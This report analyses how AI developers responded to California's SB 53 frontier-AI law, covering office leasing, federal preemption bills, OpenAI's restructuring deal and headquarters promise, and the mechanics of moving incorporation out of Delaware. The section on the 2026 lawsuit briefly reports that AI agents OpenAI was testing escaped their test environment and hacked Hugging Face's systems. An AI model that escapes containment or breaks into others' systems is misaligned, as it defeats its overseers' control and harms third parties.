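| 475 Sansome Street, San Francisco | 115,000 | Lease for its hardware venture, November 2026 |
| Bellevue, Washington | 292,000 | Expansion from 69,000, February 2026 |
| Puck Building, New York | 90,000 | Lease in place by late 2026 |

*It's official* (Malone Méndez, 2026) gives the Mission Bay total. The Bellevue figures come from another Malone Méndez (2026) report, about an additional OpenAI site in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco. The Sansome Street offices could hold hundreds of employees, according to *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026). The three Bay Area rows add up to about 1.55 million square feet, four times the space in Bellevue and New York. At 200 square feet per worker, a common rule of thumb, that is room for more than 7,000 people. This is an estimate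 of capacity, and OpenAI may be leasing space years before it hires people to fill it.

A long lease also doesn't prevent a company from leaving. OpenAI sublet most of its Mission Bay offices from companies that no longer needed them, including Uber and Gap. If OpenAI wanted to leave California, it could look for a subtenant too. The leases show where the company expected to grow when it signed them, and that changing that plan would now cost it money.

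Anthropic's filing is less informative about where its people work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that the address on it is a mail drop that many startups use, so counting relocations from addresses on official forms can mislead. Mint also reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which is about SB 53's maximum fine every twelve minutes, and $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months. Together, these figures imply a worldwide workforce of somewhat more than 5,000.

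Other AI companies also expanded in the Bay Area. Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet in San Francisco in the first part of 2026, and The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) attributes the surge largely to AI startups. AI companies accounted for more than half of the city's leasing that year, according to World Journal's *OpenAI神祕團隊 租下金山萬坪辦公室*, which retells a San Francisco Chronicle report. The city's office vacancy rate fell below 30 percent for the first time since the pandemic, which still left a great deal of space empty. In Silicon Valley, Malone Méndez put AI companies' offices at 6 million square feet or more, and Databricks, a data and AI company, had just added 180,400 square feet in Sunnyvale.

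*AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports on a national survey by the property-software company VTS. AI companies made up 46 percent of American technology firms' demand for offices, and one San Francisco district held a quarter of it. Because the survey compares California with other places, it comes closer to testing the warning that founders would start their companies elsewhere. It still can't show how many founders would have chosen San Francisco without SB 53.

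Companies also grew outside California. The Business Times' *AI companies race for space in New York* reports that New York has become the industry's largest office market after San Francisco. AI companies signed more than 8 percent of new leases in Manhattan in the first half of 2026, compared with less than 1 percent in 2020, and Anthropic occupies a 16-storey building there. The article says they want to be near their customers and investors. Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease* reports that Anthropic has also leased 24,000 square feet in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where it had just over 50 employees. Companies do not choose New York, Massachusetts or Washington to escape regulation, and New York has its own frontier AI law.

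These figures are strong evidence against a mass departure after SB 53, but weak evidence about what a stricter law would do. A developer that stays in San Francisco under a law with a $1 million fine might behave differently under one that could block a $1 billion model. The AI boom also makes a smaller effect hard to detect, since San Francisco could have had a record year even if SB 53 had discouraged a tenth of the companies that would otherwise have come. President Trump had already ordered a federal campaign against state AI laws when OpenAI signed in Mountain View, so the company may have expected SB 53 to be short-lived.

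### Seeking a federal override

Opponents of SB 53 had more to gain from federal preemption than from moving. If Congress overrode state AI laws, every developer would be free of SB 53 without having to relocate. A company that moved its headquarters to Austin would probably still be subject to the law if it kept its Californian customers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that policy analysts saw major technology firms increasingly lobbying for a national standard.

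Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing them for ten years, and the Senate rejected this 99 to 1. A second attempt, also attached to unrelated legislation, failed later that year. In March 2026 Republican leaders considered a third, as part of a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

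Meanwhile, President Trump tried to act without Congress through an executive order on 11 December 2025, which created the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The following March, the White House published a plan for Congress under which states would no longer regulate AI development but would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes that the plan itself doesn't override any state law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where they conflict.

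The most serious bill came from two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their first draft, from June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors every six months, and pay up to $1 million per violation per day. These duties are heavier than SB 53's and include the outside audits that California dropped after SB 1047. A company that supported the draft would have been accepting stricter rules in exchange for uniformity, so support for one national standard does not always mean support for weaker regulation.

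Trahan and Obernolte's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. The first two are the core of SB 53. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

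As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the year's attempts to do so through an executive order, a framework and an agency proposal, none of which is a law. Trahan's version would set a national minimum and let California go further, which would limit what companies gain from preemption. Developers would face the federal duties in every state, so the remaining reason to avoid California would be any additional requirements it imposed.

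Companies got a faster result in Colorado, where the governor signed a milder replacement for the state's AI discrimination law on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Legislators had been reconsidering the law well before xAI sued, so its suit may have had little to do with the change. But xAI had never had its headquarters in Colorado, and no relocation could have achieved the same result.

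### Campaign money and negotiated bills

Developers and their investors also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. Meta set up its own committee for California's state elections. Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs AI safeguards. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) puts AI companies' contributions to political committees in 2025 at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against preemption, and he gives the figure in passing without a breakdown. Even if he overstates it, the companies spent far more on politics than SB 53 could have cost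 them in fines, which suggests they cared more about future laws than about this one.

California legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, three days before Anthropic endorsed it. KQED reported that they had narrowed the bill to large AI programs, and linked to a Politico article that attributes the changes partly to apparent input from OpenAI and other companies.

Negotiations continued after SB 53 took effect. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which both OpenAI and Anthropic backed. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 began that year as a register of AI auditors. Both concern the outside checking that SB 53 had left out. OpenAI, which had written a letter opposing SB 1047 two years earlier, would have had little reason to support more regulation in California if it had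 a real plan to leave.

### Fewer places to go

Other states have since adopted similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and it gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

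The New York law reduces what a company could gain by leaving California. Suppose a developer moved from San Francisco to Austin, giving up its offices and some of its researchers, and a court then decided, against most lawyers' expectations, that SB 53 no longer applied to it. The developer would still have to publish a framework under the New York law if it offered its models in that state.

Developers can't count on avoiding regulation in Republican states either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Keith. He withdrew an earlier version in 2026, so the bill may fail again. Texas already has some AI rules for private companies, although they are lighter than California's on frontier models. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the Texas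 attorney general's office in November 2026, so a developer that moved there for a friendlier enforcer could already be facing a different one.

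## OpenAI's reported discussions of leaving California

On 8 September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of California. The Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *OpenAI Executives Rattled by Campaigns to Derail For-Profit Restructuring*. The executives were worried about charity law, not SB 53. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was deciding whether to oppose a restructuring that would give investors ordinary shares in the business.

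This episode was separate from the fight over SB 53, though people often confuse the two because they overlapped. The article came out on the day Anthropic endorsed the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Bonta could have sued OpenAI over the restructuring even if legislators had dropped SB 53 that week. His decision to clear the restructuring in October did not change the company's duties under SB 53.

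### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity with a Delaware charter. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The founders expected donations to cover the research, but by 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never buy enough computing power. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, that GPT-3 had required over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

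In 2019 OpenAI's board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft and other investors put in tens of billions of dollars. They came to dislike the arrangement because they held rights to a share of the profits instead of ordinary shares, and because the board in charge of their money owed its first duty to the mission.

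In late 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Roughly $19 billion, almost half of what OpenAI had raised in the past year, was conditional on its backers receiving shares in the new company. They could withdraw the money if the restructuring failed. According to Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*, the company reportedly had two years to finish before a large part of its funding could turn into debt.

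A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away assets too cheaply, so the law leaves much of the job of preventing this to state attorneys general. In Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She began her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI's board that December, citing its own duty to protect charitable assets. Either attorney general could sue, or demand a settlement in exchange for not suing. OpenAI needed both not to object, because few investors would want shares in a company whose structure a court might undo.

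Bonta also faced pressure from OpenAI's opponents. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned him to stop the conversion, have the nonprofit's assets valued and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. Meta, a competitor, also urged him to block the conversion. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, was suing to stop it and had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

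On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the most disputed part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Fortune (2025) reported that the California review continued. Bonta and Jennings still had to decide whether the charity would receive a fair stake in a company worth $300 billion and have real control over it. On 5 September they wrote to OpenAI about reports of suicides among people who had long conversations with ChatGPT, and warned that its charitable mission required it to release AI safely.

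### The Journal's report and OpenAI's denial

Three days after that letter, the Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had discussed relocating as a "last-ditch" option if Bonta complicated the restructuring. It added that a move would be difficult because OpenAI's researchers were heavily concentrated in San Francisco. The Journal did not identify the executives involved or a destination, or specify whether they had discussed moving the headquarters, the researchers or only the nonprofit's office.

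OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be a California company and had "no plans to leave". That statement and the Wall Street Journal's report could both be true, because executives can discuss leaving as a last resort without planning to do it. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) nevertheless presented the statement as a denial that executives had considered leaving, and SFist, another local news site, also reported that a spokesperson had denied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* summarised the company's position more carefully, as having no concrete plans to move.

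The Wall Street Journal went further in October, reporting in *OpenAI's Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025) that OpenAI had spent months arguing that it was central to California's economy and would be willing to leave if Bonta blocked the plan. The newspaper called this "a subtle threat". OpenAI never made such a threat in public, so the evidence for it is the Journal's reporting. The reported threat was still more specific than the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which predicted that other people would leave.

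### Whether moving would have helped

OpenAI was already incorporated in Delaware, so leaving California would have meant moving its headquarters or its staff. Either move would have hurt the state's economy, but it's much less clear that it would have ended Bonta's authority over the charity.

California's charity law also covers nonprofits chartered elsewhere, so to escape it, OpenAI's nonprofit would have had to stop operating in the state and show that it no longer held assets there. Its main asset was its stake in the for-profit company. Such a stake has no obvious location, so lawyers could have argued for years over whether it was still in California after the office moved. Moving also would not have changed the fact that OpenAI was in California in 2019, when the nonprofit transferred assets to the for-profit company, one of the transactions its critics objected to.

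Bonta could also have sued before OpenAI left. The Journal reported in October that his office had been prepared to sue. A judge might well have stopped OpenAI from completing the restructuring, or from moving charitable assets, until the case was over. OpenAI needed a quick settlement to secure the $19 billion, and a lawsuit over its departure could have delayed the money as long as one over the restructuring.

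OpenAI could also argue that, under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law would decide whether the nonprofit's directors had done their duty. The petitioners had told Bonta that the doctrine did not apply, and OpenAI's lawyers declined to answer them in the May letter. They wrote in a footnote that the choice between California and Delaware law, and the scope of Bonta's authority, were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. They also referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability", which suggests that they thought it did apply and were saving the argument for court.

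OpenAI could have made that argument without leaving San Francisco, since the nonprofit already had a Delaware charter. Winning it might not have removed Bonta from the case, because a court can apply Delaware's standards to the directors and still let California's attorney general protect charitable assets in his state. The eventual agreement was roughly similar, with Delaware law defining the directors' duties and a San Francisco court hearing any disputes.

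Even if OpenAI had fully escaped California's oversight, it could not have restructured safely from Texas or anywhere else unless Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings decided not to object. Moving the nonprofit's legal home out of Delaware as well would probably have prompted another review by her office, and Texas also gives its attorney general powers over charities.

Jennings and Bonta coordinated their reviews, and most of their conditions match.

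| Condition | California's agreement | Delaware's announced conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Yes | Yes |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release | Yes | Yes |
| Directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | The safety committee's chair and at least one other | At least two, including the chair |
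| Advance notice to the attorney general | 21 days, for four listed changes | For significant governance changes |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Quarterly with company leaders, twice a year with nonprofit directors | Not mentioned |
| Steps to reduce risks to teenagers | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Headquarters in California | Yes, with exceptions | Not mentioned |

OpenAI would therefore have faced the most important restrictions even if it had left California and Bonta had lost all authority over it. It would have avoided some meetings, the commitment about teenagers and the promise to stay in California. Jennings might have settled for less if Bonta had not been involved, but she had opened her own review and had her own advisers, so OpenAI could not have counted on that.

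### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

On 28 October 2025 Bonta announced that he would not oppose the restructuring, and Jennings issued her statement of no objection the same day. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". He told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

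OpenAI's promise to remain in California is in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, which the California Attorney General (2025) published. In its first paragraph, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to base the new public benefit corporation's headquarters there too. The memorandum does not define "headquarters" or set a minimum number of employees, so OpenAI could hire large numbers of researchers in other states without breaking the promise, provided that it still ran the business from San Francisco. The memorandum also does not restrict where OpenAI puts its data centres or change its incorporation in Delaware.

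The introductory clauses go further, describing OpenAI as a company that "will continue to increase its hiring" in California, expand its offices and generate tax revenue. But they come before the words "It is therefore agreed", and courts usually treat such introductions as background rather than separate duties. The numbered terms describe OpenAI only as "able to expand" in the state. The Journal's sources described a pledge to expand, which overstates what the company signed.

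The headquarters commitment has no end date, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. But the commitment has a large exception, since it is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. The memorandum also provides for a departure by requiring the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California.

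If the boards voted in 2028 to move to Austin, the nonprofit would have to send the attorney general all the material facts, and an incomplete notice would not count. The attorney general could hire experts to examine the move at the nonprofit's expense, within reason. The attorney general could not veto the move but could ask the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides accepted for disputes, to enforce the promise. The directors would probably reply that moving served the mission. Delaware law gives directors considerable freedom in business decisions they make carefully and without a conflict of interest, so OpenAI would have a reasonable chance of winning.

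The memorandum sets no fine for leaving. The attorney general's better threat would be to reopen the restructuring, because Bonta relied on OpenAI's representations when he agreed not to object, and he reserved all his other rights. A judge would hesitate to undo a transaction years later, especially if the public had bought shares by then, but a lawsuit that raised the possibility could worry investors enough to make OpenAI negotiate. The promise therefore makes leaving slower and riskier, but it doesn't bind OpenAI to California permanently.

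### Bargaining power or a cheap concession

The possibility that it would leave may have helped OpenAI get its deal. The Journal's October report describes a call about two weeks earlier in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bonta that he wanted to stay and would neither sue the state nor leave it. The report describes that discussion as decisive. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called Bonta to stress the importance of keeping OpenAI in the city. The company had hired advisers close to Newsom and published reports on its economic importance. In August it argued that California had attracted 68 percent of American venture capital in the first half of the year. Bonta then decided against filing the lawsuit his office had prepared.

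The timing of OpenAI's concessions makes this account less convincing. In May, four months before the Journal first reported that OpenAI had discussed leaving, the company gave up its most important demand, a for-profit company free of the nonprofit. The Journal's sources on the settlement also gave other reasons for Bonta's decision not to sue, including at least three weeks' notice of major changes and guarantees of the nonprofit board's independence.

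Jennings accepted the restructuring on nearly the same terms as Bonta, although Delaware had no OpenAI headquarters to lose and no one reported that the company had threatened to move its legal home. If fear of losing OpenAI had made Bonta much more lenient, her terms would probably have been visibly tougher. The comparison is imperfect because the two offices worked together and Bonta's position could have influenced hers. It still suggests that the threat to leave did more to persuade Bonta to settle than to weaken the terms.

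Bonta may have asked for something OpenAI could easily give. By September 2025 the company had put together nearly 800,000 square feet of offices in San Francisco's Mission Bay, according to Hoodline, and had just said publicly that it had no plans to leave. A promise with a broad exception and three weeks' notice did not require it to change those plans. Bonta could announce that he had kept a major employer in the state, which was easier to explain to voters than the voting rights of a special class of shares.

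The promise to stay probably benefited Bonta more than it burdened OpenAI, partly because of the reported threat to leave. A company gains little by promising to stay if nobody expects it to leave, but after the Journal's September report, OpenAI's promise looked like a concession.

Keeping OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco also had some legal value for the state, because California courts can hear fewer kinds of claims against a company based elsewhere. The memorandum's clause on courts covers only disputes about the memorandum, so by keeping the headquarters in California, Bonta preserved the simplest way to sue OpenAI over matters unrelated to the restructuring.

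### The stock-market listing and the 2026 lawsuit

The restructuring gave OpenAI ordinary shares that it could eventually sell to the public. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing but had not decided when to go ahead, Eadicicco and Duffy reported for CNN in *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026). By August, the listing had probably slipped to 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Financial Times.

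The memorandum has no clause ending the promise when the company goes public, but going public could make the exception more important. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' interests, although OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. New shareholders might press the directors to move the company somewhere cheaper, and the directors could cite their duties under Delaware law if they agreed.

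OpenAI has defended the agreements since signing them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware* reported that in April 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to both attorneys general that Musk's lawsuit could undermine the agreements. The next month a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, so the lawsuit could still threaten the structure that Bonta and Jennings accepted.

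Critics have accused the company of following the wording of the deal more than its purpose. The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to add another director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, graded this as meeting the minimum requirements but not the intent. If OpenAI treats the headquarters promise the same way, the missing definition of "headquarters" could matter a good deal.

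On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices. It names both the foundation and the public benefit corporation as defendants, but Bonta did not base the suit on charity law or SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

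California had more to lose by then than it had in 2025. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper puts California's share of American venture capital at about 90 percent, but also at three times that of all other states combined, which would be 75 percent. The investment had helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so OpenAI's economic importance did not always protect it from him, though it may have helped the year before.

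OpenAI's public reply did not mention leaving. Its spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A move to Texas would not have ended a case about events in July. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blamed on ChatGPT, though it was not headquartered in any of them.

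## How a company moves its legal home out of Delaware

OpenAI's memorandum with Bonta covers where the company is headquartered and contains no promise to keep its Delaware charter. Giving up a charter requires approvals and paperwork, but no employee has to move. For a listed company, the shareholder vote is usually the hardest part, because an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against the move.

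### The board's decision

Archer Aviation, an air-taxi developer with operations in California, took 14 months to decide that it wanted to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas. Its *2026 Proxy Statement and Annual Report* (2026), a document sent to shareholders before they vote, describes the process. Managers first raised the idea with a committee of directors on 6 February 2025, when several well-known companies had already left Delaware or were thinking about it. Over the next year the directors compared the courts and corporate laws of Delaware, Texas and Nevada, and considered how investors might react. The board unanimously approved the move on 15 April 2026.

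Archer planned to operate some of its early flights in Texas. It also expected Texas's written code to be more predictable than Delaware's case law, and to protect directors better against opportunistic lawsuits. Archer's chief legal officer testified before two committees of the Texas legislature in 2025 about proposed changes to that code.

A company's ties to Texas help to explain why it picks Texas over Nevada, but not why it decides to leave Delaware. Texas Pacific Land (2026), which owns about 894,000 acres in Texas, said when it left Delaware that it had no meaningful connection there apart from its incorporation. The same is true of most companies with a Delaware charter, and Texas Pacific Land chose Delaware as recently as 2021, when all its land was already in Texas.

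Boards have a legal reason to be more specific about why they want to move. The law firm Foley & Lardner, some of whose partners worked on Texas's new corporate law, warns in *DExit One Year Later* that shareholders' lawyers have begun to examine proxy statements for thin justifications. A board that complains about lawsuits in general, without saying how they affect the company, gives those lawyers something to challenge.

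### Conversion or merger

A company can change its legal home in two ways, according to *The Rise of 'DExit'* (Egan, 2026), an article by a Dallas lawyer who favours Texas. In a conversion, the company files papers with both states and continues as the same company under the new state's law, without transferring assets. In a merger, the company sets up a subsidiary in the new state and merges into it, and shareholders usually receive one new share for each old one. Conversion is generally simpler, because some contracts and permits require the other party's consent before a different legal entity can take them over.

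Listed companies could not realistically use conversion until 2022. Section 266 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the conversion statute, required the approval of every outstanding share, including shares that normally had no vote, so a single shareholder could block a move by not voting. An amendment that took effect in August 2022 lowered the requirement to a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote.

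Before the 2022 amendment made leaving simpler, companies could leave Delaware by merging, which required only a majority vote. McCarter & English's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Defers to the State of Incorporation* describes a shareholder lawsuit against one company, SGC, that had moved to Nevada this way.

### The shareholder vote

Many ordinary proposals pass with a majority of the votes cast, but Section 266 requires a majority of all the company's voting power, including shares that are not voted. If a company has 100 shares with one vote each and the holders of 60 vote, a move needs at least 51 votes in favour, or 85 percent of the votes cast.

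Broker voting rules make this harder. Most individual investors hold shares through a broker, and stock exchanges bar brokers from voting those shares on a matter like reincorporation without the customer's instructions, which many customers never send.

Texas Pacific Land's shareholders voted on 5 November 2026. The company reported that 89.4 percent of the votes cast were in favour, and that those votes represented 57.0 percent of the outstanding shares. Texas Pacific Land (2026) reported 68,941,554 shares in February in its annual report. If that number was similar in November, and "votes cast" means votes for and against, the result was roughly as follows.

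| Texas Pacific Land's vote | Shares, in millions | Percentage of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 39.3 | 57.0 |
| Against | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Abstained or did not vote | 25.0 | 36.2 |
| Needed to pass | 34.5 | Just over 50 |

The proposal passed by about 4.8 million shares. Holders of about 64 percent of the shares voted. If turnout had fallen below 56 percent, the move would have failed even with nearly nine in ten voters supporting it. The investment firm Horizon Kinetics owned nearly 15 percent of the company in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Landowner's Stock Sinks as CEO of Top Shareholder Dies* (2026). If Horizon voted all of those shares in favour, the proposal could not have passed without them.

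Archer's shareholders rejected its proposed move in June. The proposal needed more than half of the company's outstanding voting power and received 30.82 percent, according to *DExit Trends*, a survey by the economic consulting firm Analysis Group.

Most of the shareholders who voted may still have supported the move. If half of Archer's shares were voted, about 62 percent of those votes were in favour. Supporters would have been a minority of those voting only if turnout was above roughly 62 percent. Archer knew that turnout was a problem, and in its last appeal before the meeting it stressed that the move needed the support of at least 50 percent of the outstanding shares, according to Quartr's *Archer Aviation (ACHR) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Archer also accused proxy advisory firms, which tell large investors how to vote, of having conflicts of interest. That suggests at least one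 of them had recommended voting against the move.

Archer had no shareholder large enough to make up the difference. The carmaker Stellantis and Archer's chief executive, Adam Goldstein, each held about 10.4 percent of the votes, according to the *Reincorporation Tracker* from Southern Methodist University's Corporate Governance Initiative. If both supported the move, only about one in eight of the remaining shares were voted for it.

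| Company | In favour, as a percentage of all voting power | Largest shareholder's percentage of the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Finders Homes | 86 | 84 | Passed |
| Tesla | 63 | 22 | Passed |
| Texas Pacific Land | 57 | Nearly 15 | Passed |
| FirstCash | 54 | 11 | Passed |
| eXp World Holdings | 50 | 26 | Passed, narrowly |
| Archer Aviation | 31 | About 10 | Failed |

Patrick Zalupski, who holds 84 percent of the votes at the homebuilder Dream Finders, could have approved its move alone. At the other companies in the table, management had to persuade other investors. FirstCash, a pawnshop operator, won approval although its largest shareholder held only slightly more than Archer's, so a company with dispersed ownership can win, but it has little room for low turnout. At eXp, an estate agency, the proposal barely passed even though 69 percent of the votes for and against were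 in favour. Bloomberg Government's *Realty Firm Reeling From 'Rape Culture' Case DExiting to Texas* (2026) gives preliminary figures of about 80 million shares in favour and 36.5 million against.

A company whose founders hold a majority of the votes can generally move without a shareholder meeting, because Delaware law lets shareholders with enough votes approve the move by signing a written consent, unless the company's charter forbids it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved to Texas this way in December 2025 with the approval of about 78 percent of its voting power. Samsara, a software company whose two founders together hold 77 percent of the votes, used written consent to move to Nevada in 2026. The other shareholders don't get to vote, but federal rules require a listed company to send them an information statement at least 20 days before the move takes effect.

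### Filings and the effective date

After the vote, the company files a certificate of conversion with Delaware's secretary of state and files conversion papers and a new charter with the new state. It can choose the date the change takes effect. Texas Pacific Land became a Texas company on 17 November 2026, 12 days after its vote and less than eight weeks after it sent shareholders its final proxy statement on 25 September. Tesla completed its move to Texas on the day of its vote, 13 June 2024.

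Shareholders may not notice the move. When Texas Pacific Land moved, its shares kept trading on the New York Stock Exchange under the same symbol, and investors did not have to exchange them. The new charter and bylaws, the company's internal rules, took effect at the same time.

### What a move costs and saves

Tripadvisor, the travel website, was paying about $250,725 a year in Delaware, almost all of it franchise tax, when it proposed moving to Nevada, where the annual licence fee was $500. The move would have saved the company about $250,225 a year, less than 0.02 percent of its 2022 revenue of roughly $1.5 billion.

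Archer expected to save about $250,000 a year from the move, which matters more to a company that has yet to earn much revenue. Its California taxes would stay the same, according to its proxy statement. Texas also has a franchise tax, but it is based on a company's business in the state, wherever the company is incorporated.

Legal fees, filing fees and the cost of soliciting votes offset some of the franchise tax saving. Archer told shareholders that it would have to pay most of these costs even if the move did not go ahead. Its proposal failed, so it still had to pay Delaware tax as well. A lawsuit over the move could easily cost more than several years of franchise tax. For a large company, the tax saving is too small to be the main reason for moving, and the board is more likely to care about how easily shareholders can sue its members.

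### What changes and what stays the same

A company that moves to Texas can require shareholders to bring governance disputes in the Texas Business Court, which began hearing cases in 2024. Archer's proxy statement listed this as a risk. Judges on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes, serve 12-year terms, while judges on the Texas court serve two-year terms. Texas also has far fewer precedents, so directors may have to wait for a court to answer questions that Delaware courts settled long ago. Foley & Lardner, which helped write the Texas law, still considers Delaware decades ahead in precedent.

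Moving to Texas also changes the standard for judging directors' conduct. When a Delaware company makes a deal with its controlling shareholder, other shareholders can sometimes win a lawsuit by showing that the terms were unfair, even if nobody deliberately broke the law. At a listed Texas company, a shareholder generally has to overcome a presumption in the directors' favour and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

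Shareholders may also lose the practical ability to bring derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. Texas law lets some companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the stock before they bring such a suit, and Archer planned to require the full 3 percent. The company was worth about $3.7 billion at the time of its vote, so a shareholder or group of shareholders would have needed about $111 million of stock to sue.

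The vote to move to Texas can be the last one shareholders get on limits to their rights. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lessons from ExxonMobil* explains that a Texas company can put a minimum ownership requirement for suing management in its bylaws, which the board can commonly amend without asking shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* (2025) reported that Tesla's shareholders rejected proposals to curb the board's use of Texas law in November 2025. Tesla can therefore, without consulting shareholders, keep smaller investors from suing its management.

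A company can change its legal home without moving its headquarters, staff or operations. Texas Pacific Land's headquarters and staff were already in Texas when it gave up its Delaware charter. Archer would have kept its California operations. Egan, who welcomes the trend, concedes that moving a charter often brings a state little economic benefit compared with moving a headquarters or operations.

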